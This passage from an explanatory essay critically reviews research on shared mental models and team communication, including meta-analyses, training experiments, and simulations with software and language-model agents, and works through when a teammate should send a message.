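Success may produce agreement, because a winning team has reason to keep its methods and its members see those methods work. A failing team may argue about what went wrong. The 65-study analysis describes influence in both directions, where repeated interaction creates common knowledge that then guides later interaction. Lim and Klein measured beliefs three weeks before the assessment, so the assessment can't have caused the agreement. But the teams had already trained together for ten weeks, and their early successes could have affected both their agreement and their assessment results.

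Ability may also produce both sharedness and performance. In *Team Composition, Cognition, and Effectiveness* (2010), 67 three-person teams carried out a simulated search-and-capture task. Teams with higher average cognitive ability had models that were both more accurate and more similar. If ability correlates with sharedness at 0.5 and with performance at 0.6, sharedness and performance will correlate at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 even when sharedness has no effect on performance. That is slightly more than the average correlation in the 23-study meta-analysis.

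Those figures are probably too high for most teams. If ability correlated at 0.3 with both shared beliefs and team success, it would account for only 0.09 of the correlation between them, so most of a 0.29 correlation would remain. A study has to measure ability to find out how much it accounts for. It also has to measure experience, which could help members do the job well and lead them to see it in the same way.

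The 65-study analysis controlled for team cohesion and team process, which together explained 11.6% of the variance in performance. Adding team cognition raised this to 18.4%. In the 2017 update, the increase was from 11.7% to 16.7%. So team cognition explains some of the variance in performance that cohesion and process don't. But these models include transactive memory as well as shared beliefs, and they leave out ability and experience.

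The 65-study analysis also found nearly the same link between shared models and performance in experiments (0.31) as in other studies (0.32). However, an experiment can randomise something other than the teams' beliefs, such as stress or workload, and only measure the beliefs. The correlation between beliefs and performance is then no better evidence of cause than a correlation from a non-experimental study.

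### Training experiments

A better test is to change teammates' models and see whether performance changes too. Researchers were slow to run such tests. *Process mapping and shared cognition* says that the field had plenty of theory but far fewer methods for developing shared models, and that researchers had only recently begun to test training systematically.

In *Performance implications of leader briefings and team-interaction training*, Marks, Zaccaro and Mathieu (2000) put 79 three-person teams through a tank-battle simulation. They varied whether teams received training in how to interact, what kind of briefing their leader gave, and whether the battlefield was familiar. To measure mental models, they asked members to set out the sequence of actions each teammate should take. Both the training and the briefings improved the models, and teams with better models communicated and performed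 better, especially on unfamiliar battlefields.

*The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (Marks, Sabella and colleagues, 2002) reports two experiments on cross-training, in which team members learn about one another's jobs. The training, which ranged from hearing about a teammate's role to practising it, made members' models of how the team should interact more similar. In teams with more similar models, members coordinated and backed one another up more effectively, which accounted for these teams' better performance.

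These experiments show that training can change shared models, because teams were randomly assigned to receive it. The links from shared models to coordination and from coordination to performance are still correlations, because nobody randomly assigned teams to have similar models or to coordinate well. A soldier who practises a teammate's job may also become more skilled, more motivated or more willing to help, and any of these could improve performance without a closer match between beliefs. The results fit mediation, but they would look much the same if training improved both skill and agreement and only skill affected performance.

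A rough calculation can show whether a mediation claim is realistic. Suppose cross-training raises sharedness by half a standard deviation, and the whole 0.29 correlation between sharedness and performance is causal. Training should then improve performance by 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.145 standard deviations through sharedness. If trained teams actually improve by 0.5 standard deviations, most of the gain must have come from something else. Reliably detecting a gain of 0.145 by comparing trained and untrained teams would take about 750 teams in each group, far more than any of these experiments had.

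A cleaner experiment would vary teammates' agreement but not their skill. For example, researchers could teach every rescuer one of two equally good search routines, then pair half of them with someone who had learned the same routine and half with someone who had learned the other. Any difference in success between matched and mismatched pairs would be hard to attribute to skill. The Minecraft study that gave teammates conflicting marker meanings created this kind of mismatch, but used it to test a detection program.

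Researchers can set software agents' beliefs directly. When the household-agent tests synchronised two agents' knowledge of objects, tasks became about a quarter shorter for the newer models, but success rates barely changed. The BW4T pilot provides no evidence on whether shared beliefs predict success, because it never scored the agents' beliefs.

### Where more overlap doesn't help

Similarity should help most when teammates' models are accurate, because agreeing on a mistaken belief may only help a team do the wrong thing efficiently. The 2005 laboratory study by Mathieu and colleagues supported this for teamwork models, as teams did best when those models were both similar and of high quality. Lim and Klein expected the same interaction among the soldiers they studied but didn't find it. Their study was poorly suited to detect it because teams with similar models usually had accurate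 ones too, so few teams agreed on a mistake.

Smooth teamwork can also hide a shared error. For example, the language-model household teams clashed less once they could exchange messages, but they completed fewer tasks.

Specialists, like the pilot and the radar officer, need only partial overlap, and the value of overlap also varies with the type of team. In the 65-study analysis, shared models had a weaker link with performance in action teams, such as military crews (0.25), than in decision-making teams (0.40). This is surprising because the theory was developed to explain fast-moving crews with no time to talk. The link with process did fit the theory, as it was stronger in action teams (0.33) than in decision-making teams (0.15).

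Differences in mental models can even be useful when a team needs new ideas. *Do inconsistent mental models impact performance?* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) used data from 104 managers and 312 members of their teams, mainly in food-industry sales. Inconsistent models were associated with worse execution of existing plans but more innovation. The harm to execution was smaller when managers explained the rules or showed members how they would benefit, and the gain in innovation was larger when managers let members develop their own views. The study can't show whether the inconsistency came before the innovation, since people who try new things may come to see their work differently.

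Lim (2022), not the Lim of the soldier study, raises the broadest challenge in *Shared mental models and task decomposition*. Lim argues that if a team can split its task into separate parts, its members don't all need similar models, and unnecessary overlap may overload them with information. How much overlap is necessary, and between whom, depends on factors such as the task's complexity, how cleanly it divides and how work passes from one person to the next. Researchers should therefore measure sharedness and performance for the relevant subgroups as well as for the whole team. Lim suggests this could explain why some studies find no link between sharedness and success.

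In the earlier team of four, the two pairs each matched at 0.9, but the overall average was 0.37. If the job has pairs work independently, a team in which everyone matches at 0.5 may well do worse despite its higher average, because each person matches less closely with the only teammate they work with. In a study that used the team average, this would count as evidence against shared mental models.

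Lim's argument is conceptual, without new data, and the existing evidence on it is mixed. The 65-study analysis found no teams with low interdependence, so it couldn't test the clearest cases. Consistent with Lim's argument, sharedness was more strongly linked to process when members depended on one another heavily (0.34) than moderately (0.21). But its link to performance was weaker when they depended on one another heavily (0.28) than moderately (0.38).

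Even when a task splits cleanly, someone has to split it, and teammates have to agree on where one part ends and the next begins. Dana and Lee had trouble only in the room where the division had changed without one of them knowing. Lim's point still holds for the details inside each part, and it is a good reason to ask about boundaries and handovers first.

### A checklist for judging a claimed link

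1. Check what the study measured. "Team cognition" may include transactive memory, and a questionnaire may record only whether members *think* they agree.

2. Look at who judged performance. Times, counts and simulation scores are safer than ratings by someone who watched the team agree, provided they reflect what the team can control.

3. Count teams, not people. Lim and Klein surveyed 548 soldiers and sergeants but had 71 cases. With fewer than about 90 teams, a study that finds nothing may easily have missed a typical link.

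4. Find out whether the correlation is corrected for unreliable measures, then square it. A "strong foundation for performance" may turn out to account for a tenth of the variance.

5. Check the order of events. The researchers should have measured beliefs before performance and, ideally, recorded how well the team was already doing.

6. Look for other explanations that the study ruled out. Ability, experience and the quality of training are the most important. If teams come from several units, the comparison should be between teams in the same unit.

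7. See whether the study scored accuracy as well as similarity and analysed them together. If it has only one of the two, it can't say which matters more.

8. If the study claims mediation, ask what it randomised. Random assignment to training shows what the training did, but doesn't show that shared beliefs were the reason.

9. Ask who needed to agree, and about what. A team average may be the wrong score if the work splits between subgroups or specialists.

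10. Count the measures and outcomes that the researchers tried. One significant result among ten is weak evidence unless they had named it in advance.

11. For a meta-analysis, look at the range across settings and at the number of samples behind each comparison. An average from three samples can change completely when a fourth arrives.

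## Deciding when teammates need to communicate

One radio call from Dana would have prevented the second search of room 4. Lee wouldn't have known to ask, because he had no reason to doubt his belief about the room. Correlations between sharedness and success compare whole teams, so Dana can't use them to decide whether to make the call. A more useful rule for a single message is to send it when the teammate probably lacks a belief or has it wrong, the belief affects the teammate's next choice, and the expected gain outweighs the effort of communicating.

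### A worked example

The rule can be written as a sum:

Net value = P(belief missing or wrong) × P(this leads to a bad choice) × P(message gets through) × loss from the bad choice − cost of the message

Suppose Dana has just left room 4. She is 95% sure that Lee doesn't know she searched it, and thinks that if he doesn't, he is 90% likely to search it next. A search takes 90 seconds. Lee hears about 90% of calls, and a call takes 10 seconds of their combined time. Calling him would therefore save an average of 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 90 = 69 seconds of searching, or about 59 seconds after subtracting the time for the call.

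Lee also doesn't know that Dana has finished room 3. But that room was hers from the start, so the chance he will search it is perhaps 2%. Telling him would save 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 90 = 1.5 seconds but take 10.

With these numbers, a call is worth making if the chance of a wasted search is above 10/(0.9 × 90), or about 12%, so Dana doesn't need precise estimates. Timing matters more. A call that reaches Lee halfway through searching the room saves about half the search time, and one that reaches him after he has finished saves none. If she is calling about room 4 anyway, adding "and room 3" takes a second or so.

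The calculation assumes that Dana is right. If she overlooked a casualty in room 4, her call would cancel the search that might have found them. False messages can do far more harm than wasting the time spent on them, as happened when the household agents discussed a kettle that didn't exist.

### What good human teams send

Researchers who study people can rarely observe these probabilities, so they count messages. A common measure is the anticipation ratio, which MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty used in a 2004 chapter on communication overhead. It is a team's total number of messages divided by its number of requests. A team that sends 5 requests, 5 replies and 20 unrequested messages has a ratio of 30/5 = 6. A high ratio is supposed to mean that members anticipate what others need.

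In *Implicit Coordination Strategies for Effective Team Communication*, Butchibabu and three colleagues (2016) write that a team volunteers more than it requests if its ratio of total messages to requests is above 1. If the total includes the requests, that can't be right, because no team could score below 1. A team that answers every question and volunteers nothing would score 2, so 2 is a better baseline. The ratio also ignores whether anyone needed the messages, so it would rise if Dana read out the colour of every door.

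Butchibabu and colleagues tested 13 teams of four people in BW4T. The players sat behind boards, kept silent and chose messages from menus. The easiest task was to collect six blue blocks, and the hardest was to collect six blocks of five colours in a fixed order. The researchers call unrequested messages "implicit" coordination, but elsewhere the term usually means coordinating without any message.

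The researchers sorted unrequested messages into two kinds. "Deliberative" messages were about blocks the team still had to deliver, such as "Room A2 contains a yellow block". "Reactive" messages were other status updates, such as "I am in Room A1". This roughly separates messages that are relevant to a teammate's next choice from those that aren't. It differs from the split between intentions and world knowledge, because a deliberative message can report world knowledge, such as the location of a yellow block.

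On the hardest task, the five fastest teams sent unrequested messages at a higher rate than the five slowest (p = 0.013) and had higher anticipation ratios (p = 0.012). They also sent deliberative messages at a higher rate, but the p-value of 0.039 was above the paper's threshold of 0.017, which was adjusted for multiple tests. On the easiest task, the slowest teams sent more reactive messages (p < 0.01).

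The message rates seem to be per second, so a team that finishes sooner has a higher rate even if it sends the same number of messages. On the hardest task, teams averaged 3.4 messages and 26.3 seconds per block, or 0.13 messages per second. The same calculation gives 0.09 and 0.12 for the other tasks, which fits the paper's overall rates of 0.1 for unrequested messages and 0.01 for requests and commands. If two teams each send 20 messages and one finishes in 130 seconds and the other in 190, the faster team's rate is 0.15 and the slower team's is 0.11. The anticipation ratio is the stronger evidence here because time cancels out, but it comes from ten teams picked for being fast or slow.

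A much larger body of evidence suggests that the amount of talk matters less than its quality. Marlow, Lacerenza and colleagues, in *Does team communication represent a one-size-fits-all approach?*, a 2018 meta-analysis, pooled 150 studies of 9,702 teams. These are some of the correlations with performance, corrected for unreliable measures:

| What the studies measured | Samples | Corrected correlation |
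|---|---|---|
| Quality of communication | 78 | 0.36 |
| Frequency of communication | 51 | 0.19 |
| Information elaboration (members contribute information and use it) | 11 | 0.52 |
| Knowledge sharing | 12 | 0.44 |
| Objective counts, such as number of emails | 10 | 0.15 |

Communication frequency accounts for under 4% of the variance in performance, and communication quality for 13%. The correlation between frequency and performance likely ranges from −0.13 to 0.51 across settings, so in some settings teams that talk more do worse. The paper's confidence intervals seem to be for the uncorrected correlations, since the overall correlation of 0.31 falls outside its interval of 0.23 to 0.30. But the intervals for quality and frequency don't overlap, so the difference between the two looks reliable.

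It is less clear what "quality" adds to the rule. Many of the quality measures ask members questions such as whether colleagues kept them "in the loop", and members of a successful team may rate its communication more highly because the team succeeded. The meta-analysis also gives no ideal number of messages. Marlow and colleagues couldn't test whether performance rises with the amount of communication and then falls, because few of the studies reported that amount on a common scale.

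It also found no sign that communication matters more when members depend heavily on one another. The correlation was 0.27 for highly interdependent tasks and 0.39 for less interdependent ones. The rule would predict the opposite, but the less interdependent group had only ten samples, and even those teams had to interact to some extent.

*Investigating The Mechanisms That Drive Implicit Coordination In Teams* (Hoeft, 2006) reports an experiment on what makes people start anticipating a partner's needs. Sixty pairs planned routes for an unmanned aircraft and an unmanned ground vehicle. The quality of each person's own mental model of the task was the best predictor of anticipation, ahead of both actual and perceived sharedness. This may be because people have to understand the task before they can tell which facts will matter to someone else.

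Pairs also tended to talk more when their perceived and actual sharedness didn't match. This included pairs who wrongly thought they agreed, which is surprising because people who think they agree should see less need to talk. Perhaps a partner's unexpected actions prompted the extra messages.

### A planner that treats messages as actions

With software agents, researchers can build the rule in and observe its effects, as Alshehri, Miller and Sonenberg did in *Modeling Communication of Collaborative Multi-Agent System under Epistemic Planning*. An ordinary planner looks for actions that will change the world to meet a goal. An epistemic planner also tracks what each agent believes, so a goal can be "everyone knows where the survivors are".

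In this system, a message is an action like any other. An agent can report a survivor at position 1 only if it believes a survivor is there, and the report makes the other agents believe it too. The planner includes the message only if the plan requires the others to have that belief, so nobody has to write a separate rule about when to communicate.

The study compared this selective policy with staying silent and with reporting every new observation. It tested each policy with teams of three or four agents, on two map sizes and in five scenarios, for a total of 60 combinations. It ran all 60 in a grid world, where agents looked for three survivors, and another 60 in a version of BW4T.

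The clearest comparison is between two scenarios on the smallest grid, which had nine positions and three agents. The agents only had to search the grid in the first scenario, while in the second every agent also had to learn where the survivors were.

| Policy | Search only: messages | Search only: actions | Search only: sharedness | Everyone must know: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective | 0 | 15 | 0% | 18 |
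| Silent | 0 | 15 | 0% | 28 |
| Tell everything | 3 | 18 | 8.33% | 18 |

When the goal was only to search, the selective agents sent no messages, scored zero on this measure, and finished in 15 actions. The agents that told one another everything scored 8.33% and took 18 actions. Each message counts as an action, so their three extra actions match the three messages they sent. The messages were unnecessary, but they didn't confuse the agents or slow down the search itself.

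When every agent had to know the locations, sending messages reduced the total number of actions. Selective agents took 18 actions, made up of 3 messages and 15 moves and observations. Silent agents took 28 because each had to go and look for itself. Each message therefore saved a little over four other actions. With four agents, each message saved seven, because one broadcast saved more agents from having to look.

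BW4T shows selectivity more clearly, because only two of its four blocks were needed. In the small three-agent version where everyone had to know about the deliveries, selective agents sent two messages and took 37 actions, while tell-everything agents sent four messages and took 40 actions. Across the team and map sizes of this scenario, silent teams needed 94 to 121 actions, and selective teams needed 37 to 47.

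### Why a sharedness of 8.33% can be enough

The subject overlap of 8.33% means that all the agents could answer 3 of the 36 queries. Alshehri and colleagues wrote the queries to cover whether each of the grid's nine positions had been observed or not and whether it held a survivor or not. The three that all the agents could answer gave the survivors' locations, which were all that the goal required everyone to know.

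Most of the other queries concern things that agents had no need to share. If one agent has searched position 7, a teammate with its own positions to search gains nothing from knowing about it. A full score may also be impossible, because "observed" and "not observed" seem to count as separate queries (four queries for each of nine positions gives 36), and only one of the two can be true.

The score also depends on the size of the map. The 12-position grid would have 48 such queries, so the same three answers give 3/48 = 6.25%, the figure in the paper. The agents share as much useful information as before, but their score is a quarter lower.

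More importantly, the queries leave out the plan. One planner assigns the work to all the agents, who take turns and know the plan from the start, so even silent agents don't search the same position twice. If the measurer added nine questions about who is assigned to search each position, the agents in the search-only task could answer all nine, and their sharedness would rise from 0% to 9/45, or 20%. Dana and Lee also started with a common plan, but they ran into trouble when Dana departed from it. These agents don't face that problem, because nobody changes the plan halfway through.

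So the result shows that a score can miss the beliefs a team relies on, not that agents can work together without shared beliefs. It also gives a simple test for a set of questions. If a team can reach its goal optimally and still score 0%, the questions don't cover what the team needed to share.

### Was the team faster, or the planner?

The paper also reports that the selective policy reduced "completion time", which it defines as the time taken to "solve a planning task" and measures on a desktop computer. This is different from the time agents take to finish the search. In one scenario, one chosen agent had to report all the survivors to a commander. On the smallest grid, selective and tell-everything teams both had plans with 23 actions and three messages, but their completion times were 1.34 and 7.74 seconds, respectively. Since the action and message counts were identical, they can't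 explain the gap, but extra computation to find a plan can.

This affects the paper's most striking figure, which is that the tell-everything policy took 119% longer on average than the selective one in the grid world. Much of that increase comes from the single scenario with the largest team and map, where planning took 30.69 seconds instead of 3.4. The tell-everything policy needed only 3% more actions than the selective one, while silent teams needed 24% more.

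Planning time still matters if a robot has to pause to plan, but it should be reported separately. The selective policy wasn't better in every scenario. In the search-only scenario, silent teams took the same number of actions as selective teams, and the planner found their plans slightly faster because it had no messages to consider.

### Keep the plan, change it quietly, or tell the team

The planner above works out everyone's actions together, whereas *ConTaCT* (Unhelkar and Shah, 2016) lets each agent decide for itself during the task. In its rescue setting, all the responders have to reach a casualty before a deadline. On average, 30% of the squares on their map are wrong, and they can see only the squares next to them.

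Each agent keeps an estimate of what its teammates know. If a teammate is silent, the agent simulates the teammate's likely route and what it would have seen on the way. When the agent itself discovers something new, it compares three expected rewards:

- α: keep the current plan
- β: change its own plan and say nothing
- γ: tell the others, so that everyone can change plans, and pay for the message

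The agent picks the highest. If there is a tie, it prefers α to β and β to γ.

The team's reward is the lowest reward of any member, because the rescue succeeds only when everyone arrives. Suppose agent 1 is 14 steps from the casualty and agent 2 is 20 steps away. Each step or message subtracts 1 from the reward. Agent 1 discovers that a passage marked as blocked is open, which would shorten its own route by 4 steps and agent 2's by 8.

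| Option | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Team reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| α: keep the plan | −14 | −20 | −20 |
| β: change quietly | −10 | −20 | −20 |
| γ: tell and change | −11 | −12 | −12 |

Agent 1 sends the message. If the passage helped only agent 1, all three options would be worth −20 and agent 1 would send nothing. It wouldn't take the shortcut either, because the team would still have to wait for agent 2.

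ConTaCT has a useful safeguard against the spread of guesses. The sender shares its whole map and labels every part it knows to be accurate, and the receiver copies only the labeled parts. A rule like this would have kept the kettle out of the other household agent's beliefs.

Unhelkar and Shah compared ConTaCT with silence and with a policy under which agents could use new information only after sharing it. These are the results when each message cost 1:

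| Grid | Agents | Trials | Silent: success | ConTaCT: success | ConTaCT: messages | Share first: success | Share first: messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 2 | 50 | 84% | 84% | 5 | 86% | 45 |
| 10 × 10 | 5 | 50 | 52% | 70% | 32 | 78% | 95 |
| 25 × 25 | 5 | 20 | 35% | 35% | 21 | 40% | 53 |

ConTaCT sent at least 60% fewer messages than the share-first policy on every grid. On the smallest and largest grids, however, it succeeded no more often than the silent policy, despite sending some messages. The 10 × 10 grid gives the most informative comparison. There, ConTaCT completed 35 tasks, compared with 26 for the silent policy and 39 for the share-first policy. ConTaCT sent 32 messages and completed nine more tasks than the silent policy, or between three and four messages per extra task. The share-first policy sent 63 more messages than ConTaCT and completed four more tasks,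 or about 16 messages per extra task.

The paper sets the penalty at a million for a failed task and 1 for a message. With that penalty for failure, completing the four extra tasks would justify sending 63 messages unless the penalty per message exceeded about 63,000. The gap of four tasks in 50 could be due to chance, but if it is real, ConTaCT sent too few messages. It also completed 35 tasks to the other policy's 39 when messages carried no penalty, which suggests that agents sometimes failed to recognise when a message would be useful, perhaps because they judged its value from a faulty map.

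The task also makes silent changes of plan unusually safe. In the model, one agent's movements don't affect another's, so a responder that changes its route can't get in anyone's way. The problem in Room 4 was different, because Dana changed her plan silently and Lee repeated her work. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) describes CommPlan, a later framework that applies similar decisions to a robot working with a person, including what to communicate as well as when.

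### The Alignment Factor

*Communication to Completion* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a software team of language-model agents, with one manager and between 4 and 16 workers. Each agent takes one action per 15-minute time step. A chat message takes 3 minutes, an email takes 9 minutes plus writing time, and a meeting takes 30 minutes.

Each agent has an Alignment Factor for each of its tasks, between 0.01 and 1. It starts at 0.3. After an agent receives a message, a language model judges how much the message helped it understand the task and adjusts the factor. Work then follows a simple formula:

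Progress = hours worked × Alignment Factor

At a factor of 0.3, ten hours of work produce three hours' worth of progress. Meetings raised the factor by 0.27 on average. With h hours available for the task, an agent that skips a half-hour meeting makes 0.3h of progress, and one that attends makes 0.57 × (h − 0.5). Attending therefore produces more progress if h is more than about 1.06.

The factor's name is misleading because it compares an agent's understanding with the task, not with a teammate's, which makes it closer to accuracy than to sharedness. Two agents could both score 0.9 and still be planning to write the same piece of code. The factor isn't a strict measure of accuracy either, because the prompt printed in the paper gives the judge the task description and the messages but no finished solution to check them against. A clear and specific reply could therefore raise the factor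 even if it was wrong.

The larger problem is that the formula assumes the link between understanding and progress. Four workers at 0.3 make 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 hours of progress per hour, so a 24-hour task should take them 20 hours and a 40-hour task 33.3. The paper reports 20.0 and 33.5 for teams that didn't communicate. Those results follow from the arithmetic and would be the same if the agents knew nothing about software. The simulation can compare ways of spending time on communication under the assumption that alignment speeds up work, but it can't provide evidence for that assumption.

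On the 40-hour task, the results for the main model, GPT-4o, were:

| Policy | Completion time (hours) | Time spent communicating (hours) | Alignment Factor | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 33.5 | – | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Fixed schedule, every four hours | 36.25 | 8.12 | 0.53 | 1.10 |
| Free talk | 28.0 | 14.55 | 0.65 | 1.43 |
| Cost-aware | 24.75 | 7.02 | 0.55 | 1.62 |

Agents that talked freely, meaning without simulated delays, reached higher alignment than the cost-aware agents, 0.65 against 0.55, but were less efficient. They spent more than 14 hours communicating, twice as long as the cost-aware agents, which left less time for the task. The team that communicated on a fixed schedule did even worse. It raised the factor from 0.30 to 0.53 but finished later than a team that never communicated.

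An average factor also doesn't show when agents reached it. An agent that goes from 0.3 to 0.6 after one hour of a ten-hour job makes 0.3 + 5.4 = 5.7 hours of progress. If it gets there after nine hours, it makes only 2.7 + 0.6 = 3.3 hours of progress, even though it also ends at 0.6. Lu and colleagues plot how alignment grows over successive rounds, but they don't test how much of the cost-aware agents' advantage came from asking earlier.

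The paper describes efficiency as productive work divided by total time investment, but the published values are the task's nominal hours divided by completion time (40/24.75 = 1.62), so they add no information beyond the completion times. The cost-aware policy's gain over free talk is 13% on the 40-hour task (1.62/1.43) and 9% and 11% on the two easier tasks, while the abstract claims more than 40% over unconstrained interaction. Among newer models, tested on the 24-hour task, the gain ranged from 7% for GPT-5.2 to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With five runs per policy and one task at each level of difficulty in the main comparison, a 13% gain is only borderline evidence that the cost-aware policy is better.

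The cost-aware agents also communicated differently from the successful BW4T players. On average, they sent 9.3 requests for help or clarification, 8 replies, 1 meeting invitation and 0.3 progress reports. That is an anticipation ratio of 18.6/9.3 = 2, the same as for a team that answers every question and volunteers nothing. An agent in this simulation knows when its own alignment is low, so it can ask for help at the right moment, whereas Lee had no such warning about room 4. The result therefore doesn't show that asking works better than anticipating.

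### Scoring the decisions themselves

A researcher with a log can directly measure whether the team sent the right messages, which total messages, anticipation ratios and alignment scores don't measure. Each time a member learns something new, the researcher records whether a teammate already knew it, whether knowing it would have changed the teammate's next choice, and whether anyone sent it in time.

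With software agents, researchers can determine whether a belief would change a teammate's action by copying the teammate's state, adding the belief to the copy, and checking whether the copy chooses a different action. With people, researchers can ask someone who knows the task to judge this from a replay without hearing the messages, so that the team's own decisions don't influence the judgment.

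Suppose a team learns 40 new facts, of which 8 were worth passing on:

| | Worth sending | Not worth sending |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 6 | 9 |
| Not sent | 2 | 23 |

The team sent 6 of the 8 useful messages (75%), and 6 of its 15 messages were useful (40%). If sending a message takes 10 seconds and omitting a useful one leads to a 90-second search, the nine unnecessary messages wasted 90 seconds and the two missing ones wasted 180. This team would do better to send a few more messages, even if some were unnecessary, although looking only at the 40% figure might suggest that it should talk less.
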